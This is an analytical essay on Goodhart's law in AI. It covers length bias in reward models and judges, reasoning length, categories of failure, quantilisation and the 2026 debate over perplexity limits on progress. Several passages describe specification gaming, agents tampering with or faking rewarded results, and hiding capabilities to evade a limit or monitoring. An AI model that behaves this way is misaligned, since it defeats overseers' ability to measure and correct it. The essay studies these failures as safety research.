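In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from preference training came with longer answers. They trained language models against reward models on general questions, technical questions and conversations. On the general questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the reward gain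 remained on general questions, compared with 27% in conversations and 53% on technical questions.

These figures don't show that length caused the other 98%, because training changed the length and content of answers together. A reward model that scored answers only on how much information they contained could produce the same figures if longer answers contained more information.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models standing in for human annotators then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. They preferred the answers from length-only training about as often as those from ordinary training. The rates were 56% for length-only and 58% for ordinary training on general questions, 59% and 58% on technical ones, and 64% and 63% in conversations.

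Another comparison counts against this apparently strong evidence that the annotators liked length. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers to each general question, the average length was 141 tokens and the win rate was 48%. The model trained on the length rule averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model pushed it towards more descriptive answers and away from repetition. Without the penalty, answers to general questions grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. So training for length probably improved something other than length. This is the reverse of the typed-in grade, since training on the proxy helped here and selecting on it did not.

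To isolate the effect of length, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked a language model to make answers longer or shorter and change nothing else. The model also fixed typos and tidied the prose, so they had it rewrite each result to restore the original length, then compared the first rewrite with the second. The effect of the tidying cancels out if the model tidies the same way in both directions and the tidying adds the same amount to the reward for both texts.

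The correction matters in the eight randomly drawn forum answers that Reber and colleagues print with their scores. The longer text scores higher all eight times when we compare each original with its first rewrite, but only five times when we compare the two rewrites. Across the reward models they tested, the corrected effect of length was much smaller than the estimate from a plain comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

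Later experiments found that the effect varies a lot between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can grow longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a wordy version of the correct one of about 477. The experiment measured how often each model scored each correct version above the incorrect one. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but did well when it was wordy, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one.

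Developers also use language models as judges that choose between answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested both kinds of editing in the table above. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was cut short. The score in the middle column below is the share of the 50 pairs in which the judge chose the padded answer, minus the share in which it chose the unpadded one.

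| Judge | Preference for padding | Choice between complete and cut-short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | All five judges chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | |

Someone who saw only ordinary answers might find that all five judges favour length, since longer answers often contain more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a doubling in the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in AI judges' rankings, and of 3 places in six-turn conversations. The study compared answers to the same question but did not edit them, so it can't distinguish a judge like Llama from one like Claude.

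### Human ratings

People also tend to rate longer answers higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot answers in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, ratings were associated at least as strongly with features such as length and formatting as with text-based measures of factuality, creativity and other qualities that a survey had asked the raters about. The median answer was only 57 words long, so many of the longer ones may have included something useful that the others left out. Raters differed in how much weight they gave to length, and those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave it less.

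When researchers deliberately lengthened answers, people often liked them less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double-rewriting method to answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Three people judged each pair. Excluding ties and split votes left 89 questions, and the majority preferred the longer version for 33.7% of them. Four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. On these questions, then, added length tended to raise an answer's reward even though people tended to dislike it, as a causal failure requires.

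The edits added more than padding, though. One sample answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, but it is also much more pompous. If people disliked it, the reason could be the pompous style or extra detail that the short question didn't call for.

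In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that lawyers reacted differently. They had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document in a pair was almost always longer. To separate quality from length, they kept the better document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was now the longer of the two by the original margin. If the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the rewritten one would have about 1,300. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the altered ones.

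Their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues interpret this with a simple model in which Q is the advantage from quality, L is the advantage from being longer, and reversing the lengths only changes the sign of L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over a coin toss. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

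The model wrote the longer documents from scratch, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these may contain more useful analysis, so this result doesn't show that lawyers like padding. In the invented example, some of L may come from added facts. The size of the difference in length also seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the two differed by at most 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by more than 960. If length itself influenced the lawyers, they may have been using a rule of thumb that the longer document is more thorough.

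Both experiments can be right. Someone who asks a chatbot a one-sentence question may want a short reply, while a lawyer who asks it to analyze a contract may want every exception covered. A modest increase in length could then lower ratings in one setting and raise them in the other, so no single curve would describe how ratings depend on length in both.

### Real quality

There is much less evidence on whether longer answers are better. In the mathematics experiment, Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed, so the extra 300 words could not improve it. This design is useful for testing a reward model but provides little evidence on whether a pupil learns more from a longer explanation.

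*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between clinical answers with separate ratings of their safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but often no better on the qualities that matter for safety. If the goal is safe medical advice, length looks more like a mere correlate than something that helps up to a point. But nobody edited the answers to test the effect of length, and the longer ones may have been better in ways the safety ratings didn't measure.

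A rater's mistake can therefore change the category of failure. Suppose raters mistake length for thoroughness and give padded answers higher scores until they get bored. A developer who wants high ratings benefits from padding up to that point and risks extremal failure beyond it. If the developer instead wants accurate answers and uses the ratings as a proxy, even the first padded sentence doesn't help, so the failure is causal.

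### The length of reasoning before an answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. On mathematics problems, researchers can check the final answer directly, without a reward model or human rater to judge its quality. Longer reasoning also lets the model work through more of the problem, so it could plausibly improve the answer.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers made a model think for longer. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length went from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but had fallen to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. One would expect this pattern if thinking longer does improve accuracy, but the benefit levels off and then reverses. This is much better evidence for an extremal failure than anything in the experiments on answers.

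One explanation for the curve comes from work by Wu and colleagues, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises: errors accumulate with each step, at a rate that depends on how hard the steps are. Suppose, for example, that a model solves a problem in N steps, and that the chance of an error at each step is

1/N² + 0.01

Dividing the problem into more steps makes each one easier, but even a trivial step goes wrong 1% of the time. If each of N steps fails with probability 0.01 + 1/N², the model gets everything right about 55% of the time with 2 steps, 82% with 10 and 59% with 50. For a more capable model, with 0.25/N² instead of 1/N², the best number of steps falls from 10 to 5. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the errors to limits on the model's attention, the mechanism by which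 it draws on earlier text. Either explanation would make length a real cause of both the gain and the loss in accuracy.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models' repeated attempts at the same mathematics questions. The attempts with the shortest reasoning were on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones, while the longest were 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate across all the benchmarks. Someone who knew only this correlation might conclude that extra reasoning always hurts.

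A common cause could explain much of that pattern. Harder questions may produce both longer reasoning and more errors, and *SmartThinker* (2026) reports that length generally rises with difficulty. However, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls length a poor proxy for difficulty, because models often write a lot about problems they could solve with little or no reasoning. Difficulty also cannot explain differences between attempts at the same question. A likelier common cause there is an early mistake, which lowers the chance of success and makes the model write more as it tries to recover.

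Other studies that only compare attempts do find that accuracy rises with length before it falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds this pattern for Qwen3 and gpt-oss, although their correct reasoning is shorter on average than their incorrect reasoning. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranks ten attempts at each question by length. In three combinations of model and test, the second- or fourth-shortest attempt was the most accurate, and in another it was the shortest. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as a consistent finding.

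These curves resemble the one from the forced-thinking experiment but are weaker evidence about causes. If wrong turns make reasoning longer, the curves would still fall at longer lengths even if extra length did no harm. Forced thinking has a different problem, which is that a model made to continue after it would have stopped may start to doubt a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* gives some reason to worry about this. Accuracy improved with more computation, but it would have been higher still if each attempt had stopped when it first had the right answer. That rule can't be used in practice, because it requires already knowing the answer. The harm may therefore come from continuing past a solution rather than from length itself, and longer attempts may be fine on problems that need them.

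### Can an experiment settle the category?

An experiment can show whether a failure is causal or extremal if the experimenter first decides how to lengthen the text and what counts as the goal. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity about interventions is unavoidable, and point out that different instructions to the rewriter change different attributes. When the added text is padding and the goal is correctness, the failure is causal. When the added text is reasoning and the goal is accuracy, the best evidence favours extremal failure. Extremal failure also seems likely when new material is added to an answer, since a complete answer is better than one cut short but useful things to add eventually run out. When the goal is high human ratings, the experiments disagree, and none of them separates padding from new material well enough to explain why.

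A better experiment would start with short, ordinary and very long answers, and lengthen each by perhaps a fifth, once with padding and once with relevant facts. It would record the reward model's score, ordinary users' ratings, and the judgement of experts who check the content. If facts helped the short answers but not the very long ones, and padding helped neither, each of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's two examples would correctly describe part of what happens.

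Training probably produces a mixture of this kind. Suppose a model that gets more reward for longer answers starts from the 100-word answer in the invented example. It adds facts until the answer reaches 160 words, which raises the value from 25 to 28, and then pads it to 240 words, which lowers the value to 16. A plot of value against length would rise and then fall, like a purely extremal failure. To see that padding was harmful from the start, someone would have to add it to the original 100-word answer, where the first 20 words of padding lower the value from 25 to 22.

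## Whether the category changes what one should do

In the invented example of a model that lengthens its answers, a limit of 160 words would have stopped the model just before it began to pad. The same limit would not help an editor who pads a 100-word answer from the start. If other cases are like this, anyone repairing a measure needs to know which kind of failure occurred.

Garrabrant's 2017 post gives separate advice for each category. For extremal failure, it recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it falls far outside the domain where people learned to trust the proxy. For causal failure, it recommends choosing among existing options instead of changing the proxy or, where that is impossible, checking that the proxy causes the goal before changing it. For regressional failure, it recommends choosing the option with the highest proxy value, since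 no other option has a higher expected goal value, even though the result will fall short of what the proxy suggests. So an employer should prefer a mark of 4 to a mark of 3 if the only problem is luck, but perhaps not if marks of 4 tend to come from typed-in grades.

For AI systems, Krakovna and Kumar's *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* recommends taking the proxy less literally when the failure is extremal. Quantilisation does this by adding some randomness to the choice. In inverse reward design, the system treats its stated reward as a guide only to the situations its designers had in mind. A third method penalises the system for disturbing things the designers forgot to mention, such as the vase. For tampering, Krakovna and Kumar would change the causal graph so that the agent gains nothing by tampering. For example, an overseer could approve or reject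 the agent's actions directly, instead of rewarding results that the agent might fake.

People may react to a measure that is applied to them. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends working out how the measure relates to the goal, and then using secrecy, randomisation or choosing the metric afterwards to make it hard to manipulate. One example is a school that grades pupils by where they sit. Suppose that pupils at the front do better because motivated pupils choose those seats. Working out this relationship should show the school that rearranging the seats will achieve very little. But if the school keeps its grading rule secret, pupils have no reason to move, and a front seat remains a sign of motivation.

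Secrecy therefore keeps the proxy usable for selection but does not make it a cause. For example, moving a bored pupil to the front of the class does not make the pupil less bored. Manheim warns that secrecy can also make a system seem unfair and undermine trust.

Two simpler ways to limit optimisation are to stop early and to renew the data. Stopping early requires an independent check on the goal, because the proxy usually keeps rising after the goal has peaked. Renewing the data means collecting new examples at the proxy values that optimisation has reached, as in the repeated retraining that Gao, Schulman and Hilton analysed. This should correct a proxy whose relation to the goal changes outside the range of the old data. It can also expose a causal failure if the new data include the results of interventions on the proxy. For example, a school that enters marks its pupils did not earn,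 and then follows those pupils into their jobs, will find that the marks no longer predict how well they do.

### Quantilisation

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI in 2015, is a more exact way to limit optimisation. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that experienced head teachers would make for a school. The quantiliser ranks these plans by a proxy, such as predicted test scores, and keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q is 0.01). It then picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the original distribution. If q is 1, it imitates the head teachers, and as q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan they might make.

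Write γ(a) for the trusted probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Throwing away the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which the proxy may have missed completely. As long as c(a) is never negative, it follows that

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

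The sum on the right is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. As MIRI explains, a quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that sum when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

Suppose one trusted plan in 10,000 would ruin the school, doing 1,000,000 units of harm, and the others would do none. Imitating the head teachers has an expected harm of 100. If the ruinous plan also has the highest predicted scores, someone who maximises the proxy will certainly choose it and do the full 1,000,000 units of harm. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a 1% chance of choosing it, so its expected harm is 10,000. The calculation doesn't require knowing which plan is ruinous or why.

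In Garrabrant's ball example, picking at random from the top 1% of points gives an average M of about 2.7 and an average G of about 2.1. An unlimited search ends with M at 5 and G at 0. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because the chosen answer can't do more harm than all n answers combined. With 100 samples, the expected harm is again at most 100 times the original. But if the proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 100 averages 2.51, while a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67. This fits Taylor's result that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

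*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. Suppose the proxy never underestimates the goal and overestimates it by k on average for the trusted actions. Then the quantiliser's expected goal value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. The guarantee works out as follows for normally distributed proxy scores and an invented k of 0.01.

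| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee comes from a moderate q. However, if the proxy can also underestimate the goal by any amount, only imitation has a guarantee. Huge errors in both directions could then cancel out, leaving a small average error on the trusted actions, and the quantiliser might keep only the overestimates. If the proxy can underestimate by any amount but overestimates by at most a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation.

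Carey also tested quantilisation in three simulated games, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach the finish quickly, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to stay upright and cover distance, but its proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points, though Carey counted this as unwanted.

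Agents that maximised the proxy did badly at the real goal in all three games, and the quantilisers beat them. Compared with imitation, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better in the robot game, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the car game and in pinball. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that real quantilisers have only a sample of the trusted behaviour and learn to copy it imperfectly, so they may fall short of the guarantee.

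The guarantee also weakens when a quantiliser makes many choices in a row. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual choices, each with a probability of 1% under the trusted distribution. Someone who acts on that distribution would make all ten with probability 1 in 10²⁰. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes each choice separately, and the unusual option always has the highest score, the probability is 1 in 10¹⁰, 10 billion times higher. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on how people specify the trusted distribution.

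### Limits do not make a correlate useful

If an action has no effect on the goal, limiting the proxy won't give it one. A teacher who simply types in higher marks won't improve the pupils' later job performance, however low the limit, and a stricter limit on HDL would not have made dalcetrapib work. In such cases, a limit can only reduce the wasted effort and any side effects.

An employer who uses quantilisation to choose among pupils with genuine marks avoids causal failure, because sampling from existing pupils leaves their marks alone. Choosing the pupil with the highest mark would avoid causal failure just as well, for the same reason.

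It doesn't work when the options are actions. The head teacher's quantiliser samples a plan, and carrying out that plan is an intervention. If one trusted plan in 1,000 involves changing marks in the grade book, and such plans score highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose one 10% of the time. If instead 5% of the plans involve coaching pupils in model answers, and these score highest, it will choose coaching every time. Coaching does little harm, so the limit on expected harm still holds, but the pupils learn nothing extra.

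Quantilisation can therefore make causal failures rarer when they are already very rare under the trusted distribution. MIRI gives an example, though without calling it causal. A system told to cure cancer might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. A quantiliser is less likely to do so if this plan is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. The plan looks like a causal failure in the 2017 sense, because it lowers the cancer rate without making people healthier. Garrabrant, however, recommends quantilisation for extremal failure.

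### How well people can tell the failures apart

Separate remedies are useful only if people can tell which one they need. Manheim argued in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal structure is hard to infer and that caution helps less when one has it wrong. A commenter suggested having an AI explain how its plan would affect the proxy. If the goal is happiness and the proxy is an online questionnaire, people can easily see that a plan to hack the questionnaire is bad, even if they don't understand how the hack works. Manheim answered that people often don't understand the domain well enough for this. In another, more hopeful reply, Manheim suggested that an AI might identify areas where it doesn't understand the causes and be extra careful there.

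Manheim's objection seems stronger against mapping a whole system than against checking one proposed action. Testing every combination of ten factors, each present or absent, takes 1,024 tests. But a school that wants to know whether more homework would help its pupils doesn't need to know how all ten factors affect one another. It can assign extra homework at random and measure what the pupils learn. The school won't learn why the homework helped, or whether it would help in another school, but it may learn enough to decide.

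Some evidence also suggests that people classify failures inconsistently. An early user of Garrabrant's list applied it to agreement, which is a proxy for being right. As a person gains power, others give in to them more in arguments, so other people's agreement becomes less informative. The user classified this first as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal. The user also thought many of the causal examples could be regressional, but wasn't sure why. Even so, the user found the causal category the most useful for thinking about agreement and the extremal one, on average, the least useful.

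A commenter on that exercise gave an example where the wrong label would lead to bad advice. An empty inbox is a decent sign that somebody has dealt with their email, until they set up a filter that deletes every message. The commenter called this regressional, but by Garrabrant's definitions it is causal, because the filter empties the inbox without anyone dealing with the email. For purely regressional failure, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value, which here would mean keeping the filter.

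These are only anecdotes. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how often people put the same failure in the same category. Such a study would have to allow for chance, since two people picking at random among the four categories would agree a quarter of the time. It should also ask participants what they would do about each failure. People who disagree about whether editing a test is extremal or causal may still agree that the agent shouldn't have permission to edit it. In that case, knowing how the score went up is more useful than naming the category.

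### Testing with small pushes, then larger ones

A two-stage experiment can replace some of this judgement. The first stage raises the proxy slightly, by the intended method, in randomly chosen cases with ordinary proxy values. If the goal rises less than expected from the records, at least part of the correlation was not causal. The second stage tries larger increases. If the goal rises less than expected from the first stage, the causal effect weakens at higher proxy values.

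Suppose pupils who do an extra hour of homework a week score 3 points higher in a year-end oral exam that the school accepts as a good measure of learning. Keen pupils do more homework, but they would learn more than other pupils even without it. The school assigns one extra hour a week to randomly chosen pupils, and their scores rise by 1 point on average. It then assigns ten extra hours to another random group, whose scores rise by 4 points.

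| | Gain from ten extra hours |
|---|---|
| Predicted from the records (10 × 3) | 30 |
| Predicted from the small experiment (10 × 1) | 10 |
| Measured in the large experiment | 4 |

The total shortfall is 30 − 4 = 26 points. Of this, 30 − 10 = 20 points are causal, because the school mistook the effect of keenness for an effect of homework. The other 10 − 4 = 6 are extremal, because the tenth hour helps less than the first.

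In this example, the signal partly fails immediately and partly keeps working for a while, which the commenter with the empty inbox thought was impossible. Two thirds of the expected benefit is missing from the first hour, and the remaining third is real but shrinks as the hours increase.

Each part of the shortfall can affect a decision. If an hour of tutoring raises scores by 2 points, a school relying on the records would wrongly choose homework over tutoring. It would avoid this mistake by relying on the small experiment. If the school has no tutors and can supervise only ten hours of homework, it gains more by giving one hour to each of ten pupils (10 points in total) than by giving all ten hours to one pupil (4 points).

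But once the school has measured the gains, it can make both decisions from them without the labels "causal" and "extremal". The distinction is more useful beforehand, because it shows why the school needs both a small experiment and a large one.

Small increases are safer but take more pupils to study. If examination scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the school needs about 400 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a gain of 1 point from the expected 3, at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a gain of 1 point from no gain takes about 1,600 in each group. With ten extra hours, about 45 in each group are enough to tell a gain of 4 points from a gain of 10.

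The two shares can also change with the order of calculation. Suppose the school first looks at pupils who chose to do ten hours more than usual, and finds they score only 14 points higher. The records predicted 30, so the school could call 30 − 14 = 16 points of the shortfall extremal. Assigning the same ten hours at random raises scores by 4, so the remaining 14 − 4 = 10 points would be causal. The total shortfall is still 26 points, but most of it is now extremal.

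The calculations differ because the advantage that goes with keenness also levels off. At 2 points an hour it would have reached 20 points after ten hours, but it reached only 10. The first calculation counts the missing 10 points as causal, and the second counts them as extremal. The second resembles Garrabrant's sampling test, which uses cases that reached a high value on their own. Neither calculation gives the one true share of each failure, but the first is more useful to a school that plans to assign homework because it separates what a small assignment would achieve from what a large one would.

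The test doesn't help with extremes that nobody can try safely. It may also miss harm that takes years to appear, or that occurs only when everyone acts at once. One turbine on a plain can't show how much a thousand would slow the wind. Increasing the proxy in steps helps if the relation changes gradually, because the gains shrink before they turn into losses, but it gives no warning of a sudden change like the turbine's brake. In medicine, even large randomised trials of treatment targets have left it unclear whether the level or the drug caused the harm.

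### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026, developers argued about a proxy whose extremes are dangerous to test. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should measure progress by comparing their models' perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

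Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Developers often use its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until people can better understand and monitor AI.

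The goal is to keep AI from becoming more capable than people can safely handle, and the proxy is keeping loss above some limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

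*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures in Kaplan's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to show the least it can do but not the most, which is what a limit on capabilities depends on.

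Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite because it gives such text zero probability. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, but changes to the training data or to how a model divides text into tokens might be harder to judge.

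Pachocki, Kaplan and their critics do not sort these problems into Goodhart's categories. The missing Z is a causal failure in the 2017 sense. It changes the loss by a route that bypasses capability, like typing in a grade, and a stricter limit would not help. It would also be adversarial if a developer did it to evade the limit. The remedy is to close off the route, for instance by letting auditors read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also suggest that auditors could train the model further to reveal abilities its developer has hidden.

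An extremal failure is possible because the loss is moving quickly into a new range. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so it now falls farther in six months than it previously did in three years. Nobody can be sure that the old relation between loss and capability will hold in the new range. A stricter limit would help by keeping models closer to the range that people have studied. Pachocki acknowledges the related difficulty that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

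Progress through reinforcement learning is harder to classify. It raises capability while the loss stays the same, so nobody has changed the proxy, and it need not be extreme. It could become a causal failure in the second (2018) sense if a limit on loss led developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which changed how loss relates to capability. Kaplan expects such a shift and thinks it might increase the risk that models behave in unintended ways.

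Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit might leave untouched. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, while the best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%, so a limit might at most halve the speed of progress.

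But Ivanov's estimate comes from models whose developers were free to improve pretraining too, so it corresponds to the school's records rather than its experiment. If a limit made developers move their best researchers and computers to reinforcement learning, capability at a fixed perplexity might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. It might rise more slowly if further progress in reinforcement learning depends on better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially under a limit.

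The two-stage test could settle only part of this. In the first stage, researchers could use some trick to worsen a small model's loss and check whether its abilities change. That would be cheap and fairly safe, but it would cover only tricks that someone had thought of. The second stage would require training models beyond the proposed limit to see what they can do, which is what the limit is supposed to prevent.

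Kaplan proposes tracking not only the loss but also a model's overall capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capabilities would reveal the difference between GPT-4o and o3, whatever one calls the failure. Larsen and colleagues think limits on perplexity would be worth having even without these additions, since slower progress would still allow some extra time and developers could amend the standard later.
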